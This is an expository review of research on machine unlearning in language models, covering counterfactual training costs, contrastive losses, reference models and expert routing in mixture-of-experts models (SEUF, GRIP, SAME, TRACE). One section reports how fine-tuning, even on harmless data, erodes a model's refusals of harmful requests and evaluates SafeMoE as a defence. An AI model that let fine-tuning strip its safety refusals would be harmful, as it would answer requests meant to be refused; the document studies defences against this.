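Some developers try to control what the model produces in place of the removed knowledge by training it either to refuse or to give an invented answer. Training it to give invented answers is called counterfactual training. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on questions about 200 real public figures. It measures removal by the fall in accuracy on questions about those people, and damage by the fall in accuracy on unrelated questions. The table gives both in percentage points.

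| Method | Llama-3-8B: removed / lost | Mistral-7B: removed / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 45.5 / 12.8 | 53.5 / 24.1 |
| NPO | 57.2 / 18.9 | 34.4 / 17.5 |
| Training on refusals | 40.6 / 17.9 | 50.1 / 25.0 |
| Preference for refusals | 47.7 / 25.5 | 24.3 / 14.1 |
| Training on false passages | 29.9 / 38.9 | 14.7 / 23.5 |
| Preference for false passages | 55.5 / 51.1 | 49.9 / 45.4 |
| AltPO, preference for several false answers | 64.3 / 39.4 | 51.8 / 37.0 |

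Ye and colleagues divide the loss of unrelated knowledge by the loss of targeted knowledge and call the ratio Retain Cost. On Llama, it is 0.28 for gradient ascent, 0.33 for NPO and 1.30 for training on false passages. Training on false passages therefore damaged unrelated knowledge more than the knowledge it was meant to remove.

Such ratios can mislead, so comparing methods that removed similar amounts gives better evidence. On Mistral, training on refusals removed 50.1 points and lost 25.0, while training a preference for false passages removed 49.9 and lost 45.4. Gradient ascent removed slightly more than AltPO on Mistral and lost 13 points less. On Llama, however, AltPO removed 7 points more than NPO and lost 20 points more, and the ratio doesn't show whether NPO would have done better at AltPO's level of removal.

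Gradient ascent had the lowest Retain Cost on both models, although it has no stopping point. This is probably because all runs used LoRA at rank 8 on two kinds of attention matrix, and training ended before the model collapsed. The results come from a single random seed and may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

Part of the damage from training on false passages comes from contradictions among them. If one passage says a writer was born in Beijing and another says Tokyo, a training step towards one answer undoes a step towards the other. Ye and colleagues compared the gradients of pairs of passages and found that they pointed in opposing directions for nearly half the pairs of invented passages, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones. When they wrote 500 passages per person from a single consistent false biography, this opposition almost disappeared.

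Training on the consistent passages cut accuracy on the target questions to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% for inconsistent ones. Accuracy on unrelated questions hardly differed (56.6% and 57.2%). Retain Cost works out at 0.65 instead of 0.80, still about twice that of NPO. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of contradictory passages spoils the result, because target accuracy stayed near 50% until they had removed all of them. Their own ratio, Retain Cost, improved more gradually and had already fallen to 0.69 with a tenth of the contradictory passages left.

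Learning falsehoods about one group of people also made the models less reliable on other subjects. Ye and colleagues measured this with HaluEval, a test of made-up content on general subjects. They define Hallucination Cost as the fall in the share of answers without made-up content, divided by the fall in accuracy on the target questions. For Llama, that share fell from 70.8% to 66.2% after NPO and to 45.4% after AltPO, giving Hallucination Costs of 0.08 and 0.40.

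The refusal methods raised the share on Llama and lowered it on Mistral. Ye and colleagues suspect that HaluEval's scoring rewarded Llama for refusing too often. False passages also had uneven effects. Plain training on them lowered Mistral's HaluEval score by 11 points, about as much as training it to prefer refusals, which lowered the score by 10.

### Moving the features apart

If damage comes from features that the forget and retain sets share, separating those features might reduce it. Tang and Khanna add a third term to the usual objective, a contrastive loss on the model's last-layer activations. Training with this loss makes each forget example's activations more similar to those of a reworded or slightly perturbed copy and less similar to those of retained examples. RMU, by contrast, moves forget activations in a random direction.

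On WMDP's computer-security questions, the results for Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, were as follows:

| Model | WMDP, computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| SimNPO | 28.9% | 52.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.2% | 48.6% |
| Gradient difference, contrastive | 26.8% | 53.0% |
| SimNPO, contrastive | 26.0% | 52.2% |

When accuracy on WMDP had fallen to about 26%, SimNPO with the contrastive loss had lost 5.9 points on MMLU, and plain gradient difference had lost 9.5. RMU and plain SimNPO also removed similar amounts of knowledge, but RMU lost only 1.0 point on MMLU, while SimNPO lost 5.5. The contrastive loss improved the other methods, but they still did more damage than RMU, although none of the contrastive versions removed exactly as much knowledge as RMU did.

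Tang and Khanna tested a wider range of abilities after removing TOFU biographies from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They compared SimNPO with and without the contrastive loss on 13 measures of knowledge, mathematics, coding, truthfulness, common sense and instruction following. Eight scores were higher with the contrastive loss, and the largest drop was 3.7 points, on HumanEval. No difference exceeded 1.2 standard errors where they could calculate a standard error. They conclude that the loss preserved these abilities and don't claim that it improved them.

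The standard errors also show how large a loss each test could have missed. MMLU has thousands of questions, and its change of +0.3 points had a standard error of about 0.6, which rules out a loss of more than about a point. HumanEval is much smaller, and its change had a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 7. Both models had already gone through unlearning, so the table would not show damage common to both.

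Adding the contrastive loss to SimNPO at standard strength raised the overall unlearning score from 0.69 to 0.79 but made answers on the forget set less coherent. A classifier's average probability that these answers were clean text fell from 0.87 to 0.59. At 0.3 times the standard strength, the overall score was 0.77 and the answers were as coherent as SimNPO's. A developer who chose the strength by overall score alone would pick the standard setting, which scores 0.02 higher but produces less coherent answers.

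### The missing reference model

Zhang and colleagues define the aim of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. The ideal reference is therefore a model retrained without that set. In TOFU, this retraining takes little compute because the model learned the biographies in a short fine-tuning run, and researchers only need to repeat that run with the remaining authors' biographies.

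Most methods fail when researchers check them against this reference. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer right answers to wrong ones. A value below 0.05 means the two models differ detectably. Tang and Khanna tried 11 methods and combinations on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the highest value was 0.002. On the 3-billion-weight model, one of the 11 passed, with a value of 0.52.

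Removing too much can cause a mismatch with the retrained model, just as removing too little can. MUSE's privacy leakage measure tests whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the texts. Zero is ideal, a negative value means that traces remain, and a positive value means that the texts have become less familiar to the model than unseen texts would be. Tang and Khanna also applied the measure to TOFU. On the larger Llama model, the contrastive loss moved SimNPO's privacy leakage from −49 to +55, yet the overall unlearning score rose from 0.77 to 0.81. This can happen because the score counts progress towards the retrained model on each measure of removal and caps it at 100%, so overshooting is not penalised.

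Developers seldom have a reference model that was pretrained without the unwanted knowledge. To make one, they would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage of a model's development, for every removal. They would also have to find every document that conveys the knowledge, and in a large collection of web text there is no clear boundary between documents about a hazardous field and the rest.

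On WMDP, Tang and Khanna therefore use 25% in place of the retrained model's score. They note that a retrained model would probably do better, since general knowledge helps rule out wrong options. SimNPO lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 28.9%, which is 79% of the way to 25%. But if a retrained model would have scored 30%, SimNPO already lowered accuracy slightly too much, and the contrastive version's further drop to 26.0% is extra damage rather than better removal.

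How much it matters to match a model retrained without the data depends on the reason for the removal. With private data, matching that model is the goal. With hazardous knowledge, a retrained model might still infer dangerous facts from ordinary science, so a developer may want to remove more than retraining would. In that case, the developer couldn't use a retrained model to measure how much loss in neighbouring subjects is unavoidable.

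## Measurements of routing in mixture-of-experts models

Unlearning methods designed for dense models tend to do more damage to MoE models. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU to two MoE models and two dense ones. They tuned the settings for each model and compared the fall in accuracy on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge with the fall on MMLU. Most of the MoE runs lost far more accuracy on MMLU than the dense ones. RMU lowered the MMLU score of Qwen1.5-MoE, which uses 2.7 billion of its 14.3 billion weights for each token, from 59.8% to 35.6%, where guessing would give 25%.

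### Expert choice during unlearning

To find the cause, Zhuang and colleagues recorded which experts the routers picked. The other MoE model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, picks six of 64 experts for each token in each MoE layer. If its routers spread tokens evenly, each expert would process 9.4% of them. On the WMDP forget set, about 6 to 9 experts per layer processed most of the tokens. This suggests that a developer could remove a narrow topic by changing only a few experts, although an expert that often runs on a topic doesn't necessarily store facts about it.

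Zhuang and colleagues discovered expert selection shift by comparing the experts picked for the forget set during gradient ascent with the original model's choices. The overlap fell steadily as unlearning went on. It also fell when the routers' weights were frozen, because the model's internal representations drifted.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that gradient ascent can make the model's answers about the topic less likely by shifting the text to experts that contain little knowledge of it. Those experts then receive the unlearning gradient and lose abilities the model used for other subjects. The experts that held the knowledge no longer process the text, so the update doesn't change them.

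The evidence for this account is partly correlational, since overlap and utility fell in the same runs. The overlap also describes routing on the forget set, whereas utility depends on how the model handles everything else (*GRIP* (2026) measures overlap on the retain set instead). A more direct test is to restrict which weights gradient ascent can change:

| Weights trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP / MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP / MMLU |
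|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9% / 59.8% | 38.0% / 55.0% |
| Routers and experts | 29.5% / 33.9% | 24.6% / 31.5% |
| Routers only | 25.3% / 29.8% | 23.8% / 33.2% |
| Experts only | 25.4% / 32.4% | 26.0% / 34.4% |

Neither restriction protected utility. In the router-only runs, every expert kept its original weights, yet both models scored close to chance on WMDP. Rerouting alone can therefore produce the low score that a successful removal would produce. It can also destroy utility, so damage to the wrong experts can't fully explain the loss.

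### Unlearning in a single expert

The method that Zhuang and colleagues propose, also called SEUF, first chooses an expert by its affinity score:

affinity of expert i = average over texts of (average over tokens of gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the weight the router gives expert i for a token, or zero if the router didn't pick that expert. SEUF computes these weights as probabilities over all the experts, before dropping those the router didn't pick. In the first section's example, four experts scored 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router kept two, so the values of g are 0.644, 0.237, 0 and 0. A count of tokens would treat the first two experts as equally important for this token. A sample of about 100,000 tokens is enough to rank the experts, since its top six experts in each layer overlapped by 94% with those from the full forget set.

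SEUF then trains only the expert with the highest affinity in the whole model, along with the router in its layer. Together they make up 0.06% of the weights. Because all earlier layers stay frozen, the activations that reach this router can't drift, and only a change in the router's own weights can alter its choices. An extra term in the training loss discourages such changes:

anchor loss = ‖g − a‖²

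total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss + α × anchor loss

The list a contains 1 for the target expert and 0 for the others. If expert 1 is the target in the example, the anchor loss is 0.356² + 0.237², or about 0.18. If the router stopped picking expert 1, the loss would be at least 1. The loss reaches zero only when the target expert gets all the weight, so it pushes the router towards that expert instead of preserving the original mixture.

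Adding SEUF to RMU raised Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU accuracy after unlearning from 35.6% to 53.5%. WMDP accuracy was similar in both cases (25.4% and 26.1%), so the gain didn't come from removing less hazardous knowledge. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, adding SEUF to RMU raised MMLU accuracy from 45.4% to 54.2%, but it also raised WMDP accuracy from 25.3% to 28.6%, so part of the MMLU gain may reflect weaker removal. Adding SEUF to NPO on the same model raised MMLU accuracy by only 0.9 points. All these results come from single runs, and SEUF used a different learning rate and batch size from most of the methods it was compared with.

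The NPO runs also provide little evidence about NPO itself, because Zhuang and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes the method almost identical to gradient ascent.

### What produces the gain

If SEUF works because it stabilises routing, removing the anchor loss should cause considerable harm. Zhuang and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of real people. MMLU accuracy was 54.9% with the anchor loss and 54.4% without it, and the model lost the targeted knowledge completely in both cases. But the anchor loss had little damage to prevent on this task, because ordinary gradient ascent only reduced MMLU accuracy from 55.5% to 52.0%. The test would be more informative on WMDP, where ordinary unlearning did much more harm.

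Another experiment applied RMU to a randomly chosen expert. On Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU accuracy stayed at 59.5%, but WMDP accuracy fell only to 35.1%. Changing a single expert can leave utility almost intact even when that expert is chosen at random, which suggests that much of SEUF's benefit comes from the small size of the update. The choice of expert mattered more for how much knowledge the model lost. The pattern was weaker on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy there was 27.2% on WMDP and 51.8% on MMLU with the random expert, compared with 28.6% and 54.2% with the expert SEUF selected.

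Zhuang and colleagues also ranked the leading expert of each layer in DeepSeek-V2-Lite by affinity and applied unlearning to one expert at a time. MMLU accuracy was between 54.4% and 54.9% for the tested experts with affinities above 0.09. It fell to 42.6% for an expert with an affinity of 0.084 and to 23.6% for one with an affinity of 0.062. An expert that contributes little to the forget set probably has to change a lot before the model's answers change.

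### One expert or several

A topic that activates 6 to 9 experts in every layer might seem to require changes to several of them. In SEUF's tests with gradient ascent, however, changing more experts left lower MMLU scores:

| Experts trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51.0% | 57.1% |
| Three in one layer | not given | 37.0% |
| Six in one layer | 46.5% | 25.7% |
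| Three in different layers | 28.5% | 42.2% |
| Six in different layers | 25.7% | 38.7% |
| One, plus four shared experts | 35.5% | 24.5% |

Shared experts run on every token, so changing them affects every subject. For the other rows, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that updates to several experts in one layer partly cancel out, while updates in different layers disrupt several stages of processing. This explanation fits the results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not Qwen1.5-MoE, which did better when the experts were in different layers.

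These comparisons are supposed to be at equal removal, with a score of about 0.25 on the forget test. That target makes sense for WMDP, where guessing among four options gives 0.25, but on RWKU complete removal would give zero. The main results also list the same 57.1% for Qwen1.5-MoE next to a forget score of 0.006, so the RWKU runs may not be at equal removal.

Other results in the same study make the case for training a single expert less clear. Expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT) trains many experts, picking them in each layer until their combined affinity passes a threshold. When ESFT and SEUF both used gradient ascent on WMDP and removed nearly the same amount of targeted knowledge, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 51.1% on MMLU with ESFT and 51.0% with SEUF. On the larger Mixtral 8x7B, the scores were 63.9% and 63.6%. SEUF was clearly ahead only on Qwen1.5-MoE, with 50.1% to ESFT's 45.1%.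 Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, argue that one expert is too few.

### Router drift during ordinary training

Routing also changes when a model learns new tasks. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a dense model for images and text, as it learned eight tasks in sequence. They added a router and several small LoRA experts to its feed-forward layers. The original weights stayed frozen and ran on every token, so a routing change affected only the added part of the output. The same change might do more harm in a model built from the start with separate experts.

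The researchers saved the routers and experts after each task, then combined parts from different stages. In one test, they kept the experts and activations from the end of the first task, a set of science questions, and replaced only the router with later versions, so any loss of accuracy on that task had to come from the router.

| Router saved after | Routing overlap | Fall in first-task accuracy |
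|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | 0.933 | 0.8% |
| Task 3 | 0.929 | 1.1% |
| Task 4 | 0.926 | 1.4% |
| Task 5 | 0.931 | 1.6% |
| Task 6 | 0.934 | 1.5% |
| Task 7 | 0.912 | 2.1% |
| Task 8 | 0.927 | 1.3% |

Most of the drift had happened by the end of the second task, when overlap was 0.933. After the eighth, it was 0.927. The largest loss, 2.1%, came after the seventh task, when overlap was lowest. But overlap indicates loss only roughly, since it was almost the same after the second and sixth tasks, while the loss nearly doubled.

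This intervention shows that router drift can cause forgetting by itself, although the effect was small. With no constraint on its routers or experts, the model lost 11.9 points on the science questions over the full sequence. Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of changes in the experts. They froze the experts saved after each later task and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy didn't return to its original level, and the largest drops came after the second and fifth tasks.

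Some of that loss was in the format of the answers. The science questions require a capital letter, while the second and fifth tasks mostly have lowercase answers. When the researchers trained the unconstrained model on the tasks in another order, its accuracy on the science questions fell to zero, but 72.5% of its answers were the correct letter in lowercase. A low score can greatly overstate how much knowledge the experts have lost.

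To limit router drift, SAME uses a method related to null-space projection. It records the main directions of past router inputs, allows updates in directions where those inputs have little component, and rescales updates in the others. This constraint raised average final accuracy over the eight tasks from 50.6% to 61.3%, and adding a constraint on the experts raised it to 65.9%.

The 10.7-point gain from the router constraint looks too large for a drift that caused a loss of at most 2.1% in the replacement test. One possible reason is that the router also decides which experts each new task trains, so a stable router can keep new tasks away from experts that matter for old ones. A test with frozen experts can't detect this effect. Differences in the training setup may also explain part of the gain, because Xie and colleagues took the unconstrained scores from an earlier publication.

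The constraint may also limit new learning. Accuracy on the eighth task, which no later training could overwrite, was 62.6% with the router constraint and 65.8% without it. On a separate sequence of six tasks, replacing SAME's rescaling with a hard projection lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 61.7%.

### Routes that mix different kinds of token

Experts can lose old abilities even if every token keeps going to the same place, because one expert may serve many kinds of token. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, measured this mixing in an MoE version of Qwen3-0.6B. They sorted tokens into kinds by subject area, the stance expressed in the text, how common the token was and where it appeared. If p is the share of an expert's old-task tokens that belong to one kind, then:

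effective number of kinds = 1 / (sum of p² over all kinds)

An expert that handles four kinds equally has a value of 4. If one kind makes up 70% of its tokens and three others 10% each, the value is about 1.9. After training on new material, the loss on old tokens rose more for experts with higher values. The researchers grouped the experts so that each group handled a similar number of old tokens, so heavy use alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. This is still a correlation, since the experts may have differed in other ways.

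They also found that the average gradients for different kinds of token were nearly perpendicular. By the first-order formula in the theory section, a small step along the average gradient for one kind would barely change the loss on the others. The damage would then have to come from curvature, larger steps, or individual gradients that conflict.

They intervened by splitting each token's activations into parts and giving each part its own router and experts. Over eight tasks, the average loss on earlier tasks fell from 11.2 to 4.5 points, but in a model with 8 billion weights it fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. The redesign changed the experts as well as the routing, so even the larger improvement doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

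### Routing and refusals

In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's refusals of harmful requests weaken as fine-tuning changes how the model routes those requests. They measured the change in routing by the KL divergence between the router's probabilities for the experts before and after fine-tuning. Unlike overlap, KL divergence detects a change in an expert's probability even when the router still picks the same experts.

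In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, drift and the share of unsafe answers increased together during training, even when the training data were harmless. The correlation was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate.

Kim and colleagues then tested the link by penalising the drift. Their method, SafeMoE, adds this term:

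drift penalty = average over requests and layers of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ and p are the router's original and current probabilities for the last token of a request. An optional setting concentrates the penalty on the experts with the highest probabilities. The method uses 100 harmful requests and by default applies the penalty once per pass through the training data. This added about 2% to training time. The table shows results after fine-tuning on a dialogue-summary task with data that also weakened refusals. The task score measures word overlap with reference summaries.

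| Model | No penalty: task score / unsafe answers | SafeMoE: task score / unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 49.3 / 62% | 48.9 / 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 50.4 / 49% | 50.6 / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 52.0 / 70% | 51.0 / 1% |

The models learned the task about equally well with and without the penalty, so SafeMoE didn't preserve refusals simply by preventing learning. It protected OLMoE less completely when the model learned to write database queries, reducing unsafe answers from 64% to 17%. SafeMoE also worked when all of OLMoE's weights were free to change, reducing unsafe answers on the summary task from 58% to 2%.

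This is good evidence that penalising drift protects refusals, but it doesn't prove that the choice of experts is responsible. A router's probabilities depend on the activations it receives, so the penalty also restrains changes in earlier layers. Results from Mixtral 8x22B suggest that this restraint is broad, because the penalty used only harmful requests but also largely preserved the model's score on a version of MMLU. In a harsher test, fine-tuning lowered that score from 78.9% to 66.5% without the penalty and to 78.4% with it. The effect was smaller in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, whose score fell from 85.4% to 77.5% without the penalty and to 79.6% with it.

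The results by layer also fit both explanations. In OLMoE, drift was greatest in the upper layers, and penalising only the upper half worked about as well as penalising every layer. Kim and colleagues attribute this to language models distinguishing harmful requests mainly after the middle layers, but changes in activations can also build up from layer to layer. Running the fine-tuned model with the original model's expert choices, without otherwise constraining its activations, would help separate the two explanations.

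## Experiments that constrain routing during unlearning

Rerouting alone can lower a model's score on hazardous questions and ruin its other abilities, as the router-only runs in the previous section showed. One remedy is to prevent unlearning from changing the routing of ordinary text. *GRIP* does this with a hard constraint on the router's weights. The experts can still change, and developers can combine the constraint with any unlearning objective.

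GRIP reports that router weights had larger gradients than expert weights during unlearning. It argues that training therefore favours changing the routing over removing knowledge from the experts.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion for each token. It has 48 MoE layers, and each router picks eight of 128 experts.

### Routing stability

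To measure how much routing changes, *GRIP* compares the set of experts picked for a token before unlearning (A) with the set picked afterwards (B):

routing stability = average of (number of experts in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

The average covers all the MoE layers and all the test inputs, which come from the retain set. The ratio, known as the Jaccard similarity, is lower than the share of experts kept, because each swap removes one expert from the overlap and adds one to the combined set. A router that keeps seven of its eight experts has a ratio of 7/9, or 0.78, and one that keeps four has a ratio of 4/12, or 0.33.

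Unlearning with gradient difference lowered stability to 0.21, which corresponds to keeping about three of the eight experts. This routing was badly disrupted but still far from random, since two random picks of eight experts from 128 would overlap by half an expert on average and score about 0.03. Even with a stability of 0.96, if every change is a single swap, one expert is swapped in every five or six choices, or eight or nine times as a token passes through 48 layers.

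The metric counts all swaps equally, however little harm they do, and ignores changes in the mixing weights.

### Which scores may change

Expert j's score for an activation x is the dot product θⱼ · x, where θⱼ is the row of router weights for that expert. If an update changes the row by δⱼ, the score changes by δⱼ · x. The simplest way to preserve routing is to require δⱼ · x = 0 for every expert and every retained activation, which is the null-space constraint from the theory section.

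This is stricter than necessary, because the router's choice depends only on which scores are highest. *GRIP* therefore uses a different rule for each expert:

- if the router originally picked expert j for x, then δⱼ · x = 0
- if it didn't, then δⱼ · x ≤ margin, where the margin is the lowest score among the picked experts minus expert j's score

In the first section's example, four experts scored 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router kept two. The scores of experts 1 and 2 must not change. Expert 3's score can rise by up to 1 and expert 4's by up to 2, and both can fall by any amount. In practice, GRIP sets the limits on these rises slightly lower to avoid ties.

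The first rule is still stricter than preserving the choice requires, since expert 1 would stay in first place if its score rose. But a higher score would also increase expert 1's mixing weight. GRIP assumes a router whose mixing weights depend only on the scores of the picked experts, so fixing those scores also preserves the weights.

The expert-specific rule leaves the router much more freedom. The router picks eight of 128 experts each time, so the average expert is involved in only a sixteenth of the choices. The researchers found that the retained activations using a given expert typically spanned about 50 directions, so that expert's row of 2,048 weights is free to move in roughly 2,000 others. The margins limit how far it can move.

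### Enforcing the rules during training

GRIP's first version adjusts the router's update at every training step. It takes the unlearning objective's update for one expert's row and removes every component along retained activations that originally used that expert. It then checks a random sample of the other retained activations. If the update would push the expert's score past its margin on one of them, GRIP subtracts just enough of that activation from the update to bring the score change back to the margin.

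Suppose a router row has two weights and the proposed update is (0.5, 1). The retained activation (1, 0) used this expert, so projection reduces the update to (0, 1). Another retained activation, (0.6, 0.8), didn't use it and has a margin of 0.3. The projected update would raise the score there by 0.8, which exceeds the margin by 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.3, 0.6), which raises the score by 0.3.

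However, the corrected update lowers the score on the first activation by 0.3, which breaks the first rule. An update of (0, 0.375) would satisfy both rules, but the algorithm in *GRIP* doesn't repeat the projection after correcting the margins. *GRIP* proves that the corrections converge within a single training step, but the proof assumes a procedure that enforces both rules together.

Other approximations weaken the constraint further. Each step enforces the rules only for the current batch of retained text. The projection also ignores directions in which the retained activations are weak, using a threshold of 0.01. Lowering this threshold to 0.0001 protected more directions, but accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions after unlearning rose from 24% to 31%, which means the model lost less of the hazardous knowledge. Raising it to 0.1 reduced routing stability from 0.96 to 0.89.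 Accuracy on MMLU was 59% at both of these thresholds, compared with 65% at the standard 0.01.

### Repairing the router afterwards

In this version, representation drift also makes the projections for later routers outdated. Recomputing every projection at every step would take too long, so the researchers update them incrementally.

GRIP's second version lets unlearning proceed without any constraint and then repairs the routers. It runs the retained text through the original model to record the routers' scores, then through the changed model to record the drifted activations. If S is the matrix of original scores and X̃ the matrix of drifted activations, the repaired router is:

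new router = S × X̃⁺

Here X̃⁺ is the pseudo-inverse from the theory section, with a tiny added term to keep the calculation stable. The formula is a linear regression, which finds the router weights that best reproduce the old scores from the new activations.

For example, a router row of (2, 1) gives a score of 2 on the activation (1, 0). If that activation drifts to (0.98, 0.2), the score becomes 2.16. The formula replaces the row with about (1.96, 0.40), which restores the score to 2 but also lowers the score on (0, 1) from 1 to 0.40. This happens because a single activation can't determine two weights, so the formula returns the shortest row that fits. The repair therefore needs retained text that covers a wide range of activations.

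*GRIP* uses a sample of 2,048 retained activations in its memory estimates. With that many activations and 2,048 weights per row, the regression can usually reproduce the old scores almost exactly. Stability on those same activations is then nearly guaranteed to be close to 1, so judging the repair requires other tests.

### What each constraint achieved

The researchers compared the versions on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using RMU to remove knowledge of computer security. The original model scored about 70% on their variant of MMLU.

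| Constraint on the router | WMDP, computer security | MMLU | Routing stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 1.00× |
| Frozen weights | 26% | 32% | 0.57 | 1.00× |
| Full null space | 38% | 68% | 0.96 | 1.67× |
| Expert-specific rules | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 1.71× |
| Repair after training | 28% | 66% | 0.99 | 1.21× |

The last row is the most informative about what causes the damage. The repair changes only router weights after unlearning has ended, yet it raises MMLU accuracy from 35% to 66%. The experts must therefore still have had most of the abilities that the model seemed to have lost. The hazardous knowledge did not return, since WMDP accuracy rose by only two points. The recovery in MMLU accuracy counts against Zhuang and colleagues' explanation that the loss of utility comes mainly from unlearning in the wrong experts.

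In another ablation, *GRIP* constrained the router on the forget set instead of the retain set. This targets the rerouting of hazardous text, but MMLU accuracy only reached 41%. Constraining both sets raised MMLU accuracy to 64%, but WMDP accuracy was 31% and training took 2.10 times as long as with no constraint. Utility apparently depends much more on where the router sends ordinary text than on where it sends hazardous text.

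Routers with frozen weights still changed which experts they selected, because representation drift altered the activations that reached them. They kept about six of eight experts on average, compared with about five when nothing was frozen, and freezing them did not improve MMLU accuracy.

*MoEEdit* (2026), a method for changing individual facts in MoE models, addresses the source of this drift by confining each expert's update to directions that a set of preserved prompts barely uses. In unlearning, this constraint would restrict the same weights that GRIP is meant to remove knowledge from.

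The full null-space constraint preserved the most MMLU accuracy but left WMDP accuracy at 38%, well above chance. The researchers think WMDP accuracy stayed high because the constraint gave the router too little freedom to change. Hazardous text is mostly ordinary language, so its activations share many directions with retained text. If the router can't change its response in any of those directions, the removal has to happen almost entirely inside experts that the retain loss also protects.

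The frozen router complicates this explanation, because WMDP accuracy fell to 26% even though the router could not change. That score may reflect a general breakdown, since MMLU accuracy was only seven points above chance. The frozen router's low stability is harder to explain. With fixed weights, it satisfies every rule that GRIP enforces during training, but its stability was 0.57 and GRIP's was 0.96. The constrained routers must therefore have gained their stability from something more than satisfying the rules. Training on the retain loss may have adjusted them within those rules to compensate for drift, but the researchers didn't test this.

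### How strong the comparison is

The results with other objectives were similar. With gradient difference, MMLU accuracy was 32% without a constraint, 51% with the expert-specific rules and 55% with the repair. The researchers tried to match removal by training every method until its score on the forget test was close to that of the unconstrained baseline. With NPO, however, neither the baseline nor SEUF got below 33% on WMDP, while the two versions of GRIP reached 29% and 25%. GRIP removed more and also kept more, so this mismatch doesn't favour it.

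However, a model scoring near 25% is guessing, so further training can damage it without lowering its score. Two models matched at 26% may therefore have changed by very different amounts. *GRIP* partly addresses this problem by testing intermediate checkpoints on MUSE's news articles, where the constrained models kept more utility at every level of removal.

A larger concern is that part of GRIP's advantage may come from a poorly tuned baseline, because GRIP's tests used the same learning rate for every method. Unconstrained RMU halved the model's MMLU score in those tests. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tuned RMU for three newer MoE models without a routing constraint, and MMLU accuracy fell much less. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on the computer-security questions fell from 57.6% to 27.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.8%. On the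 other two models, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.2 and 1.7 points. The two papers also used different models and retained text, which may explain some of the difference, and Jin and colleagues didn't report how much routing changed in these runs.

Their results also suggest that GRIP's checks on general abilities, MMLU and TruthfulQA, are too narrow. RMU lowered Qwen3.5's score on GSM8K by nine points, and gradient difference lowered it to zero while MMLU accuracy was still 78.6%.

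The comparison with dense models is much weaker evidence. *GRIP* takes its dense scores from the papers that introduced WMDP and MUSE, which used Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B. It gives Zephyr's retained accuracy after unlearning as 70%, but Tang and Khanna measured only 58.1% on MMLU for that model before unlearning. The WMDP results therefore can't show how close a constrained MoE model comes to a dense one.

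The researchers acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee that routing will be preserved. They also point out that GRIP preserves the original model's routes. The hazardous text helped train the original router, so a model retrained without that text might have sent even ordinary text to different experts. The difference is probably small for a narrow topic, but it could matter if the forget set is large or closely related to the retained text.

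### Protection that depends on routing

Even if every token keeps its original route, the retain loss may protect some experts poorly. Xie and colleagues (not the team that developed SAME) study this problem in their paper on expert calibration. Their method, TRACE, is based on the fact that a retained token can only protect an expert that processes it.

Gradient difference averages its two losses over all forget tokens and all retained tokens, including those that never reach a given expert. For that expert, this gives:

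expert's gradient = −p_f × G_f + λ × p_r × G_r

Here p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retained tokens that reach the expert. G_f and G_r are the average gradients from the tokens that reach it, and λ is the weight on the retain loss.

Suppose an expert processes 40% of forget tokens but only 5% of retained tokens, and the average gradients for the two kinds of token are the same size. With λ = 1, the pressure to remove knowledge is eight times as strong as the pressure to keep it. Raising λ to 8 would balance the two for this expert. But for an expert that processes 10% of each kind of token, the pressure to keep knowledge would then be eight times as strong as the pressure to remove it, so that expert would hardly unlearn anything.

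The formula leaves out the gradient that reaches experts through attention. A token's loss also depends on earlier tokens, so an expert that processed only an earlier token still receives some gradient from that loss. The shares p_f and p_r are therefore a good but inexact measure of the imbalance.

TRACE uses a standard outlier rule to select the experts that process an unusually large share of forget tokens. For example, if a quarter of all experts each process less than 4% of forget tokens and another quarter each process more than 10%, the cut-off is 10% plus 1.5 times the 6-point difference, or 19%. TRACE trains only the experts above the cut-off and freezes everything else, including the routers.

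It then gives more weight to retained tokens that reach the selected experts. If 5 of 100 retained tokens reach an expert that processes 20% of forget tokens, giving each of the five a weight of 4 would make the shares equal. One token can reach several selected experts, so TRACE looks for the set of weights that minimises this sum:

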